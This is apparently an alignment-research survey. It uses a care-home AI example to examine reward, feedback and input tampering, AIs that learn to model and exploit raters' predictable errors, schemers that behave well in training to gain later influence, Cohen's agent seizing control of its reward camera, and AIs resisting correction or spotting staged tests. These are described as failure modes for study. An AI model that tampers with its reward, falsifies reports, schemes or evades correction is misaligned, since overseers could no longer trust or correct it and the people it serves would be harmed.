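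Neander's theory covers perception in animals, but extending it to a trained system suggests that the AI's state is about the report rather than the residents. Training strengthens whatever led to high ratings, and clean reports led to high ratings whether or not the residents were well. Responding to the report was therefore useful in its own right, not only as a means of responding to the residents. One could reply that the developers' purposes should count, since they chose the ratings as a means of improving the residents' lives. The state would then be about the residents, and the AI would be making a mistake whenever it was satisfied with a false report. But the developers need to change what the AI does, and calling its behavior a mistake would not change it.

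### Three ways to tamper with a reward

An AI with a goal late in the chain may have reason to interfere with the stages before it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses *causal influence diagrams* to find where such reasons can arise. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, and arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an *instrumental goal* of influencing something, as a means to reward, only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. The path shows only that such a goal is possible.

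*A*₁ is the agent's first action, *S*₂ is the state of the world that follows, and *R*₂ is the reward. The developers want the agent to earn reward by changing the world, through the path *A*₁ → *S*₂ → *R*₂. But the reward function is a program on a computer, and a capable agent may be able to alter it. The diagram therefore contains another path, *A*₁ → Θ₂ → *R*₂, where Θ₂ is the program at the second step. Everitt and colleagues call using this path *reward function tampering*.

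One example is an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area times one weight, plus the number of rocks there times another. The designers want diamonds to count +1 and rocks −1, but the initial program mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the square where the user stands corrects both weights. Other squares flip a weight between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on them. A standard reinforcement learner does best by setting both weights to +1 and collecting both rocks and diamonds.

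The agent could also keep the mistaken program by walking around the user. This is *feedback tampering*, in which an agent influences how people train or update the reward function. Everitt and colleagues count it as a kind of reward function tampering because the agent again ends up with the wrong reward function.

In *input tampering*, the agent leaves the program intact but corrupts the information that reaches the program. The diagram includes an observation *O*₂, on which the reward depends, and a variable Θᴼ₂ for how the world relates to that observation. The path is *A*₁ → Θᴼ₂ → *O*₂ → *R*₂. In the grid version, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens and then walk to the goal area.

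In the care home, an AI would be tampering with the reward function directly if it edited the reward model's code to give every report top marks. It would be tampering with the feedback if it talked an inspector into generous ratings that were then used to train the reward model. It would be tampering with the input if it falsified a report. One act can be two kinds of tampering. For example, a false report may get a high score today and also fool an inspector, whose rating then trains the reward model to score similar reports highly.

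Input tampering impairs an agent that relies on the same observations as the reward function, because it can't use a camera covered in pictures of diamonds to find real ones. This problem disappears when the agent and the reward function use different observations. An AI that watched the residents through its own cameras could falsify the reports and still see everything it saw before.

Whether an influence counts as tampering depends on what the designers took for granted, so the diagrams alone don't show it. A robot changes its camera's view both when it turns its head and when it holds a photograph in front of the lens, but only the second goes beyond the variation the designers intended. An AI can also earn undeserved reward without tampering. If the report form asks about meals and medicines but not about company, an AI can get top marks with a truthful report while the residents sit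 alone all day. Everitt and colleagues describe agents with no incentive to tamper, but they note that such agents still need a good reward function.

Training an AI not to tamper also differs from giving it a goal about the right stage. On Arbital's page about environmental goals, Yudkowsky imagined somebody else interfering with the agent's reward button. An agent that had only learned not to interfere with the button might follow the corrupted signal, while an agent that had identified apricots as the cause of its early rewards would be more likely to keep producing them. He still thought training against tampering was worth trying, since in the best case an agent might learn to identify the right cause as a way of avoiding tampering.

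## Why training data can favour a model of the feedback

Imagine two versions of the care-home AI. One does whatever it expects to be best for the residents, and the other does whatever it expects the inspector to rate highly. Demski has argued that developers who only score what the two versions do can't weed out the one that models the inspector. His argument has two premises:

- Training scores outputs. It responds to what a system does or says, and treats everything that happens inside as a black box.
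- A system that models the feedback process well scores at least as highly as a system with the intended concept, since the feedback process is where the scores come from.

The two versions score equally well when the inspector's rating is accurate, and the version that models her scores better when she is wrong, so scoring outputs cannot remove a good feedback model. Demski adds that this holds only if a feedback model has formed at some point in training and predicts her ratings accurately. A version with a crude model of her would lose points like any other bad predictor.

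Demski does not claim that training always produces a model of the feedback. If the ratings never erred, a model of the feedback and a model of human values would score equally well. He thinks better feedback may be the right remedy. In the meantime, he uses the argument to test proposals for training AI by asking what would happen if the system mistook the source of the feedback for what the feedback was meant to teach.

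Critics reject the argument at different points. Some reject the premise that training has to score only outputs, and propose grading the AI's reasoning as well as its behaviour. Others reject the premise that a feedback model scores as well, because they think an inspector's mistakes are too irregular or too complicated to learn. Still others accept both premises but reply that scores aren't the only influence on what a network learns, since some representations are simpler than others or already present before the ratings arrive. Someone could also accept the whole argument but doubt that an AI with an accurate feedback model would want high ratings, which is a question about goals.

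### Errors a learner can predict

A model of the feedback has an advantage only if the raters' mistakes follow a pattern. Yudkowsky thinks they do, and *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a dialogue between Eli Tyre and Wentworth, starts from his claim that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best model of their ratings would therefore include the errors and predict high scores in exactly the cases where people are easiest to mislead.

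Studies of human ratings support the first part of this. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) describe rater effects in human evaluations of AI models as systematic patterns that distort scores predictably, and note that raters can be consistent but inaccurate. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, researchers had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. An answer's assertiveness skewed how many factual errors people thought it contained. If confident wording has a similar effect on care-home inspectors, the AI can predict some of their mistakes from the wording of its own report.

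Reward models have regular errors too. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) describes a method in which a language model reads a sample of answers with their rewards and proposes, in plain words, features the reward model might be wrongly favouring. The researchers then measure how strongly the reward model favours each feature, and another language model suggests variations. If a language model can find and describe a bias from a sample of rewards, a system that trains on those rewards could presumably learn it too.

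Random errors are much less of a problem than consistent ones. A neural network can learn to recognise handwritten digits with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is still slightly more common than any particular wrong label. This is a reason for optimism about careless raters, but not about raters who are fooled by the same thing every time, because then the most common label is the wrong one.

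Wentworth objects in the dialogue to calling such errors a "bias", which suggests that ratings are slightly off everywhere. He thinks ratings are predictably very far from what people want in many kinds of situation. One of his milder examples is a day at a theme park, where queues took up 95% of his time but perhaps 30% of his memory of the day. An inspector who asked residents each evening how their day had been would get similarly distorted answers, and an AI could raise the ratings she collected by giving residents one lively hour before she called.

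Tyre describes how training can make such errors more common. When people rate an AI's own outputs, training reinforces the misrepresentations they miss and discourages the ones they catch, so accidental misrepresentation gradually becomes more skilful. He considers having people instead rate a fixed set of descriptions that the AI can't influence. But developers would then fit a reward model to those ratings, and he concedes that the AI would learn to exploit it in the same way.

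### Comparing the two by length

*Description length* gives a rough measure of when the data favour a feedback model. Each explanation of the ratings is scored by adding the number of bits (binary digits) needed to state it to the number needed to record the ratings for someone who already has the explanation. The explanation with the smaller total is better. Recording a rating that has probability *p* under the explanation takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a very probable rating takes almost none and an improbable one takes many. The method is equivalent to a Bayesian comparison in which every extra bit needed to state an explanation halves its prior probability.

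The numbers that follow are invented for illustration and come from no study. Suppose inspectors rate each day as good or bad and get it wrong on 3% of days. Their mistakes depend entirely on things the AI can see, such as the wording of the report and which inspector is on duty. An explanation that uses only "the residents are well" gives each rating a 97% chance of being right. A correct rating then costs 0.044 bits and a wrong one costs 5.06 bits, and the average is

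0.97 × 0.044 + 0.03 × 5.06 ≈ 0.194 bits per rating.

A perfect feedback model predicts every rating with certainty, so no further bits are needed to encode the ratings. But its description is longer because it has to include the inspectors' habits. If describing those habits takes 200 extra bits and the model saves 0.194 bits per rating, it becomes the shorter explanation overall after 200/0.194, or about 1,030, ratings.

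| The inspectors' errors | Extra cost of "the residents are well", in bits per rating | When the feedback model becomes shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of days, all predictable | 0.194 | After about 1,030 ratings |
| 3% of days, half of them predictable | 0.082 | After about 2,430 ratings |
| 0.3% of days, all predictable | 0.029 | After about 6,800 ratings |
| 3% of days, all random | 0 | Never |
| Any, if the feedback model is also simpler to state | 0 or more | From the start |

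Neither explanation can predict random errors, so both need 0.194 bits per rating, and the feedback model never makes up for its extra 200 bits.

Making inspectors more careful helps less than one might expect. Cutting their error rate from 3% to 0.3% raises the number of ratings needed from 1,030 to 6,800, less than a sevenfold increase, because a rarer mistake takes more bits to encode. The 1,030 ratings contain about 31 mistakes and the 6,800 contain about 20, so in either case a few dozen mistakes are enough to offset the bits needed to describe the inspectors. With enough ratings, predictable errors on 0.3% of days favour the feedback model more than random errors on 3% of days do.

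The figure of 200 bits is arbitrary, and the number of ratings needed to reach the crossover is proportional to it. With 2,000 bits, the crossover would come after about 10,300 ratings. The example also assumes that the AI always knows whether the residents are well. In practice, it knows exactly what the report says but has to infer the residents' pain from indirect signs. If the ratings follow the report, this uncertainty makes "the residents are well" a worse predictor of them, so the crossover comes sooner.

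A bigger assumption is that the learner compares complete explanations by their total length. Gradient descent, the usual algorithm for adjusting a neural network, doesn't do this. It makes small changes to the current network that reduce the error on recent examples. It may settle on whichever representation helps soonest, after which only the remaining errors push it towards another. It may also patch the first representation without replacing it, so that the network predicts a good rating when the residents are well or when the report is unusually polished. Nobody knows how to measure the length of an explanation in terms relevant to a particular network. The calculation therefore shows the direction in which predictable errors push, but not how many ratings a real system would need.

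### Wentworth's window

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth describes how training might instead favour the intended concept. A network that has learned to predict a great deal of text may already contain a simple representation of human values, though this is disputed. When the network is then trained on ratings, which are a proxy for human values, it can score well immediately by using that representation to predict the ratings. Learning the details of the rating process would take more work. If the ratings are noisy enough, the network may never learn to model that process, even though doing so would score better.

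According to this objection, training does score outputs, but a model of the feedback would not in practice score better on the data the network gets, because the data don't contain enough information to build one.

A reviewer of the essay illustrates how few examples a learner may need. If a stranger who doesn't speak your language points at two power outlets in turn, you conclude that he means power outlets, without considering "places one should avoid touching with a screwdriver", which fits equally well. Another reviewer says that human values may be complicated to describe from scratch but simple to describe to someone who already has a good model of people. Plentiful unlabelled data could then make up for a shortage of labels. The same reviewer warns that the learner would still need some labels and some assumptions about how the labels relate to human values, and that these assumptions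 can fail in the usual ways.

Wentworth's route requires data good enough for the network to pick out human values but too poor for it to work out how the ratings come about. In the invented example, picking one concept out of a million equally plausible ones takes about 20 bits, and a rating that is wrong 3% of the time supplies at most 0.8 bits, so the AI would need at least 25 ratings to identify "the residents are well". It would need many more if nearly every day was good, since it would learn little from each rating. At about 1,030 ratings, it would have enough data to work out how the ratings come about, and the route would no longer work.

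Wentworth acknowledges that the window may not exist. He thinks most training objectives are so far from human values that even a little data would be enough to distinguish the two. Developers might still find a good objective by trying several and keeping the AIs that seem to do what people want. But this selects for AIs that seem right, and nothing in the procedure detects the ones that only seem so. He expects this to be the main way of failing, whether or not any AI tries to deceive.

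In 2020, Wentworth gave this step alone a 10 to 20% chance of working. He also gave a 70% chance that the network would contain a simple representation of human values. Multiplying the two gives 7 to 14%, and he put the chance of the whole route working at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

One reader of the essay offered a strong reason for pessimism. A network that predicts people very well might have a concept of human values, but it would also have concepts of what people *say* about values, probably one for each group with its own way of talking. If the training data come from what people say, a concept of this second kind will fit the data better than the concept of human values does, and the more such concepts there are, the more likely it is that one of them fits best.

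Wentworth agreed that this was why he expected alignment by default to fail even if networks do learn human-like concepts, and said it was basically where his 10 to 20% came from. In partial defence, he argued elsewhere in the discussion that the concepts a network learns naturally tend to be few and far apart, so there may not be many close to human values. But he accepted that some other concept is usually nearer to a crude measure than human values are. If developers trained an AI on what people call ethical on Twitter, for example, the nearest concept would probably have to do with signalling.

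The reader's objection affects the calculation above because a network that already has a concept of what inspectors say about care homes doesn't need to build a feedback model from nothing. If using that concept took 20 extra bits instead of 200, the window would close after about 100 ratings. The reader also suggested temporarily removing the concepts of what people say, in case they are easier to find than the concept of what people value, but doubted that this would work.

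Another way to stay within the window might be to stop training early. In ordinary machine learning, the first updates often capture a simple pattern in the data and later ones capture noise, so stopping early can give a better model. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Steven Byrnes considers this analogy for a hypothetical AI that learns somewhat like a brain. He doubts that the intended concept is the simpler one, since "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require a model of what the other person believes. He is fairly sure that an AI would learn "don't get caught" first, because getting caught immediately changes how the other person behaves. Stopping early would then preserve the wrong concept, and so would the other standard methods of keeping a model simple.

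Byrnes gives one plausible example but no measurement, and the comparison could have a different result for other concepts. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* describes a more hopeful case, in which "actually a tree" is an idea the AI finds useful for its own purposes, or can easily derive from ideas it uses. Reporting whether something is a tree might then be easier than simulating a human judge. The essay adds that a more capable AI may think in terms further from ours, which would make the hopeful case less likely.

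Even if the window exists, harder training tends to push a system out of it. Wentworth wrote that his route can work only when optimisation is weak or data are scarce, and that it fails when the AI finds the true optimum of its training objective. By 2023 he was more pessimistic. When Tyre asked him whether a trillion examples of happy situations would be enough to teach an AI a good concept of happiness, he replied that the AI would probably learn one without any labelled examples. But if developers then trained it hard on human ratings, he expected it to end up aimed at the rating process.

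### Feedback on how the system reasons

Demski suggests *process-level feedback*, which scores an AI's reasoning as well as its outputs. Suppose both versions of the care-home AI call a doctor for a feverish resident. The first does so because the doctor could treat her, and the second because the inspector looks for doctors' visits in the report. A reviewer who could see this difference could mark the second version down for its reasoning, even though it did the right thing.

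He concedes that an AI that interprets its ratings as intended will usually predict them slightly less well, so the feedback on its reasoning has to outweigh that disadvantage. In the care-home example, the disadvantage grows from about 194 bits after 1,000 ratings to 1,940 after 10,000, so a fixed penalty for modelling the inspector would only postpone the crossover. The reviewers would have to keep increasing the penalty or rule out modelling the inspector altogether.

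The reviewers would also have to observe the reasoning that led to the decision. If they score an explanation that the AI writes for them, the same problem arises, because an AI that models the reviewers can write whatever explanation they approve of. They would need to know which internal representation the choice depended on, and whether the AI would have called the doctor if the visit had never appeared in the report.

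In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021), Demski argues that even if the reviewers had tools that showed them all this, there would be far too many bad hypotheses to judge one by one. They could delete each one they found, but a standard Bayesian learner doesn't generalize from a deletion to similar hypotheses. It shares the deleted hypothesis's probability among all those that remain, so deleting "this inspector will approve" makes "her deputy will approve" slightly more probable.

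The learner therefore has to generalise from the reviewers' judgements. One obvious design adds a second level that learns from those judgements to recognise bad hypotheses. But nobody gives feedback on the second level, and it could go wrong in the same way, such as by learning which reasoning the reviewers object to instead of which reasoning is bad. Demski wants people to be able to judge the whole chain of thought behind a decision, including the parts of the system that judge other parts.

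No existing theory of learning covers hypotheses that make claims both about the world and about how to evaluate hypotheses, including themselves. A new observation would directly change the probability of some hypotheses. Those hypotheses count for or against others, so further changes would follow, and it is unclear what rule should govern them. When a reader suggested that a couple of people working part-time could probably solve this problem in a few years, Demski agreed that it might not be a major obstacle by itself. He expected the difficulty to come from meeting all his requirements at once.

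People may also be poor at giving this kind of feedback. One reviewer of Demski's proposal pointed out that when people think about general methods of reasoning, they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a particular case. Demski also found a weakness in a design of his own, in which each generation of components selects the next. A bad component in the first generation could select successors that looked harmless but had subtle faults, and then disappear. People inspecting the finished system would then be unable to find the reasoning they needed to mark down.

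## Whether training gives an AI a target at all

An AI can predict the inspector's ratings without wanting good ones, and it can represent the residents' welfare without acting on it. Even an AI that cared only about the residents would find a good model of the inspector useful, for instance when wording a request for more staff.

A feedback model inside an AI doesn't show that the AI is aiming at its feedback. Demski argues that scoring outputs can't remove a good feedback model, but the model might survive training as knowledge that the AI uses for some other purpose.

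The word "optimise" tends to hide the difference between training a network with reward and the network itself pursuing reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm optimises for reward by adjusting a network towards behaviour that earned more of it. The network may or may not then choose its actions in order to get reward. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a success metric from a target state that an agent acts to bring about. An AI whose training has ended still acts but no longer learns. People keep learning throughout their lives, so learning and acting are easier to confuse in them.

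### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would come to seek the reward signal itself and take control of whatever delivers it. Their example sets aside the difficulty of measuring what people want. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and software reads the number from the image and gives it to the agent as its reward.

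The agent's past rewards fit two explanations as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera. Reward could equal the number on the box (the *distal* reading) or the number the camera sees (the *proximal* reading). The agent can test which is right by putting a paper showing a different number in front of the lens. Its reward then matches the paper, so it rejects the distal reading and tries to control what the camera sees.

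The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen explained one at a time in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person would. Cohen's example is an agent that moves to a new video game after every fifty rounds and has to work out each time what counts as success.
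2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Cohen has designed an agent that doesn't, but he expects ordinary progress to produce agents that do.
3. The agent doesn't begin by regarding the distal reading as far more plausible than the proximal one. This fails for a chess program, since "winning brings reward" is much simpler than a theory about a planet with a computer on it that simulates chess. An agent that already has to understand cameras and computers can add the proximal reading at little cost.
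4. Experiments are cheap compared with what the agent could gain from them.
5. The agent has a wide enough range of actions that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win. People would try to stop the agent, so it would have to win against them.

An invented example shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.6 a day by improving the world and, if the proximal reading is right, could get 1 a day by controlling the camera. It loses at most 0.6 by experimenting for one day. If it gives the proximal reading a probability *p* and expects *T* more days of reward, the experiment is worthwhile when 0.4 × *p* × *T* is greater than 0.6, that is, when *T* is greater than 1.5/*p*. This means *T* must be more than fifteen days if *p* is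 one in ten, and more than four million years if *p* is one in a billion.

A *myopic* agent cares only about its next few rewards, so it has little reason to experiment, and Cohen considers myopia one possible route to safety. He has also worked on a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst result any reasonably plausible model predicts. Some model will predict a bad result for almost anything new, so this agent tends to avoid novel actions such as seizing its own reward.

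In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation), Cohen and Hutter explain why an ordinary agent would be dangerous. Even after the camera shows a 1, the agent can keep lowering the chance that an asteroid or a person will damage it. It would always have a use for more energy and compete with people for the energy they need to live.

Better labels may not prevent this. Developers could cover the lens themselves and press a button to mark those rewards as invalid. The proximal reading would then become "the number the camera records, unless someone has pressed the button", which would fit the data again. Cohen thought that enough such complications might make the proximal reading too unwieldy for the agent to take seriously, and he wanted somebody to investigate. But Cohen and colleagues argued that no observation could refute it, because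 everything the agent learns about its goal arrives as a message, and the message itself might be the goal.

### What reward does to a network

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning does not, in general, produce agents that optimise reward. In his sense, an agent optimises reward if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward.

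In the training methods Turner has in mind, a high reward strengthens the computations that led to the action. He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The network is probably processing the rubbish and the bin at those moments, so the computations that grow stronger concern rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that the button controls its training, but this gives it no reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened a computation about doing so.

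Turner expects a reflective robot to go further and avoid the button, because pressing it would strengthen its tendency to press the button and lead it to put away less rubbish in future. Someone who cares about her family may likewise refuse an addictive drug because she knows it would change her priorities.

Turner disputes the common reply that training selects agents for high reward and should therefore produce agents that seek it. In Turner's view, training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people have other aims.

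The claim about equal selection holds only while reward and the things that usually accompany it occur together. In the care home, they don't whenever the inspector misses neglect. Turner's account of how training works still matters, because the AI has to try exploiting the inspector's mistakes before a good rating can reinforce that behavior.

In response to Turner, Cohen said on Hear This Idea that he doubts an agent could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it. He also thinks evolution is a poor guide because it is slow and can test a disposition only by letting real people live with it. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them, but a training algorithm with a good world model could generate such cases and train on them.

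Cohen thinks some of the disagreement is verbal. When someone says that a program "just wants to win at chess", he would say that it believes reward comes only from winning. He adds that an agent acting in the wider world would need an enormous built-in bias to hold such a belief. But this translation doesn't cover a critic's example of a monk who refuses a drug. The monk understands exactly where reward comes from, and he refuses because he knows the drug would be more rewarding than any meditation and would change what he seeks.

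Cohen replied that an agent's deeper motives don't matter, because if it works out what success is from the rewards it observes and then pursues success, one can predict its behaviour without knowing why it pursues success. Another reader pointed out that someone who plays video games for a high score usually doesn't want a score that comes from cheating. This seems a good answer to Cohen, because such a player studies the score closely and acts like a reward maximiser until there is a chance to cheat, which is when the prediction matters.

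Turner's argument is also limited to methods that adjust a network's behaviour directly from reward. He accepts that an idealised agent explicitly designed to maximise reward would seek it. He had also assumed that a network has no thoughts about reward early in training, so training would have none to strengthen, but by 2025 he no longer endorsed this step. A language model has already read about rewards, raters and AIs that chase high scores by the time reinforcement learning begins, and on Turner's account training could reinforce what it has learned about them. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

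### Many influences on one decision

If training strengthens whichever computations were active, it may not give an AI one overall goal. *Shard theory*, which Turner and Quintin Pope helped to develop, describes a mind as a collection of *shards*, which are influences on its decisions. Each shard forms in particular circumstances and acts mainly in similar ones. One shard in the care-home AI might lead it to call a doctor when a resident looks feverish, while another leads it to tidy up awkward entries in a report. Its behaviour in a new situation depends on which shards become active and how strongly each one influences it.

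This makes the ghost case look less alarming. Turner says that when someone learns there are no ghosts, only the few shards that depend on ghosts lose their input, and the shards that make her protect her family keep working. He grants that one could contrive a mind in which most values depended on ghosts, but he isn't very worried about it.

Demski's ancestor worshipper is close to being such a mind, since she justifies nearly everything she values by her ancestors' happiness. Turner could reply that her justifications differ from what motivates her, and that she would feed her children whatever she believed about the dead. That reply is plausible for feeding children, but it helps an AI less with her other values, such as the rites themselves, or with deciding which of her surviving habits she would still endorse.

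Turner also rejects the sign-reversed account of a person, in which she wants the opposite of everything she pursues. He says that a shard that reliably pushes someone towards ice cream just is a desire for ice cream. This is a claim about how minds work that an observer could not derive from her behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann's result allows it as one of the assumptions an observer has to make.

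Demski restated his argument about feedback in terms of shards. Training may weaken other shards when they keep the AI from getting a good rating, but it can't weaken a shard that models the feedback and acts to raise it, because that shard gets very good ratings. If such a shard forms, developers need some other way to keep its influence small.

Demski's reply gives a good reason to expect the shard to survive, but it doesn't follow that the shard will take over. The shard usually favors the same actions as the shards concerned with the residents, and a good rating strengthens them all. It gains an advantage only when it favors a different action and has enough influence to make the AI take it. This is weak protection against a takeover in a system that tries a great many actions, and weaker still if pretraining has already given the system a good model of how people rate things.

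### Which motivations training would select

In late 2025, Alex Mallen and colleagues proposed a *behavioural selection* model that covers several of these views. It treats a motivation as a pattern inside the AI that influences what the AI does. One then asks whether the resulting behaviour would cause training to keep that pattern. Selection includes both reward updates and developers' decisions about which AI to deploy.

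Reward seekers do well on this test because they look for whatever will score highly, so training tends to keep their motivation to seek reward.

*Schemers* also do well. A schemer has a goal of its own that extends beyond training, and it behaves well because it expects to have more influence later if it gets through training. A scheming care-home AI that wanted control of the company's money, for example, would write reports that satisfied the inspector for as long as her ratings decided whether the company kept using the AI. Many other long-term goals would lead to the same reports.

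An AI with the intended motivation scores lower than these two only where the ratings are wrong, so each correction to the ratings removes an advantage of the other motivations. A collection of narrower drives, like Turner's shards, can also survive training if together they produce high-scoring behaviour.

Selection on behaviour can't distinguish a reward seeker from a schemer if they act alike throughout training. Predicting which will appear also requires estimating how likely training is to produce each motivation in the first place. That may depend on how simple each motivation is, what the network learned in pretraining, and how much extra reasoning a schemer has to do to reach the same action. The model organises these considerations but does not specify how much each one matters.

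For this reason, Turner is wary of relying on selection. He thinks it is mainly useful for suggesting possible failures, and that someone must then check whether training would build the mechanism behind each one. The two approaches are compatible, but they lead to different default expectations about a motivation that would score well but that nobody has yet seen training produce.

### Shaping desires too much or too little

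Byrnes's essay on "sculpting" an AI's desires also addresses how long reward should keep changing them. As rewards arrive, the brain-like AI he has in mind revises its estimate of how good a plan is, and its desires match the reward function more and more closely, including where the reward function is wrong. If human approval counts as reward, after enough shaping the AI will want approval even when it has to threaten people to get it.

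Developers could limit the revisions, but then the AI may receive too little shaping. Its desires will depend heavily on what it happened to experience first, and it will have to extend them to situations that no feedback has covered. Suppose developers freeze the care-home AI's desires after a year in which contented residents were always healthy. A new sedative can then keep residents contented while they are ill. Further feedback might have taught the AI that nobody wanted this, but its desires no longer change.

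Byrnes has no neat solution. He thinks blocking certain kinds of revision in certain situations could help more than stopping all revision at a fixed time. But the AI has to extrapolate in any situation where a revision is blocked.

This also makes Turner's argument less reassuring. A robot that avoids its reward button is protecting its desires from further shaping, which is good if it already wants what its developers intended. But if it has learned to keep residents contented rather than well, it has the same reason to avoid corrections as to avoid the button.

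### Telling the views apart in a real model

The accounts make different predictions about what the care-home AI would do if it found a lapse in care that nobody had recorded.

| What moves the AI | The inspector will rate the week | The AI is sure nobody will ever rate the week | The AI can change the stored rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The residents' welfare | Corrects the lapse | Corrects the lapse | Has no reason to, unless it would help the residents |
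| The rating | Leaves the lapse alone or hides it | Has no reason to act | Changes it |
| A long-term goal of its own | Does whatever keeps the developers' trust | Does whatever serves its goal | Changes it only if this serves its goal and seems safe |
| Many context-bound shards | Depends on which shards become active | Probably acts much as in a rated week | Probably ignores the chance, unless training rewarded something similar |

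Turner has proposed a test of his own prediction that uses this kind of choice. The model must come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so. It must choose a higher reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and it must try to influence the reward signal itself. Turner would not count a coding model that writes the expected answers into its program to pass the tests, because it has exploited a badly specified task and may not be aimed at the reward signal.

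A model's written reasoning is ambiguous evidence of whether it wants reward. If it writes that some action will earn a higher reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating how AIs reason in its training data. It may also want the reward as a means to something else. Turner's argument was only about agents that want reward for its own sake.

Staged choices have a different weakness, which is that the AI may suspect they are staged. A schemer that suspects a test will correct the lapse, and so will a reward seeker that thinks somebody is secretly grading it. Changing the AI's expectations inside the network would give better evidence. An experimenter could make the AI expect a good rating whatever it did, without changing its estimate of how the residents were. If it then stopped sending carers, it had probably been sending them for the rating. But this would work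 only if the network represented the residents' welfare separately from the rating, in a form that somebody could find.

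## Whether the AI's world model contains a matching concept

An experimenter can test whether the care-home AI acts on the residents' welfare only if the AI represents their welfare in some form, and it may not. The daughter thinks about her mother in terms of comfort, pain and company. An AI that learned to predict events in the home from heart rates, bed sensors and pharmacy orders might divide up the same facts differently and have no variable that corresponds to comfort. Demski calls this the *ontology mismatch* problem.

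### A goal about carbon atoms

Complexity is one possible reason human values are hard to specify. To set it aside, Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks how to write a program that would make as much diamond as possible, given practically unlimited computing power. The goal is precise, since diamond consists of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom has six protons. He still considers the problem unsolved and extremely hard.

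The first attempt in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its sensory inputs. These programs only have to predict the inputs, so although one of them may contain a detailed model of the world, its format is unknown, and there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. Rewarding the agent for seeing diamonds through its webcam would bring back the problem of faked pictures.

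The next attempt restricts the agent to models in a format the programmers understand. Suppose they know about atoms but not about nuclei. They let the agent consider only universes of indivisible atoms, in which the number 6 marks a carbon atom and every atom has a list of the atoms bonded to it. They can then write the goal directly as the number of 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s.

Later the agent comes across evidence of nuclear physics. It can't conclude that carbon atoms have parts, because none of its models allow that. Its simplest model that fits the evidence is a universe of indivisible atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside the computer, and its behavior in the real universe would be hard to predict.

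A sensible agent would decide that "carbon atom" had always meant a nucleus with six protons. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and offers no candidate formula for it. Rebinding is hard partly because it can involve a decision about values. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and a goal written before anyone knew of neutrons doesn't settle whether it counts. Similarly, once people think of a person as a collection of brain regions and abilities, they have to decide how much to care about a chimpanzee, which has only some of them. The agent could ask its programmers only if it could still find them, and its definition of a programmer might also refer to indivisible atoms.

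This can happen without the AI discovering new physics. It will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it revises its model of what they are made of. The care-home AI might likewise stop using anything like comfort as a step in its predictions once it has enough sensor data to predict without it.

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that the term "ontology identification problem" covers several problems of very different difficulty. When a new model describes the same things in finer detail, the old terms may reduce neatly to the new ones or may have no counterparts. In other cases the level of detail stays the same but the context changes, as when pointing a finger is harmless in one culture and insulting in another. Pärnpuu also discusses goals whose object turns out not to exist, as in Wentworth's ghost example.

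### Carrying a goal from one model to another

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposed a method for simple models. Each model has a finite list of hidden states and gives, for every state, the probability of each observation and the probability of each next state after each action. The programmers have written a utility function *U* over the states of the agent's old model, but the agent now believes a new one.

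De Blanc looks for a map φ that translates each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it translates into, weighted by those probabilities. He also looks for a second map in the other direction, and judges the pair in two ways:

- **Actions.** The agent translates a new state into the old model, applies an action there and translates the result back. This should come close to what the new model predicts for that action, and the same should hold when the agent starts from the old model.
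- **Observations.** A state and its translation should make each observation about equally likely.

He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. The method picks the pair of maps with the smallest total divergence, without using the names of the states.

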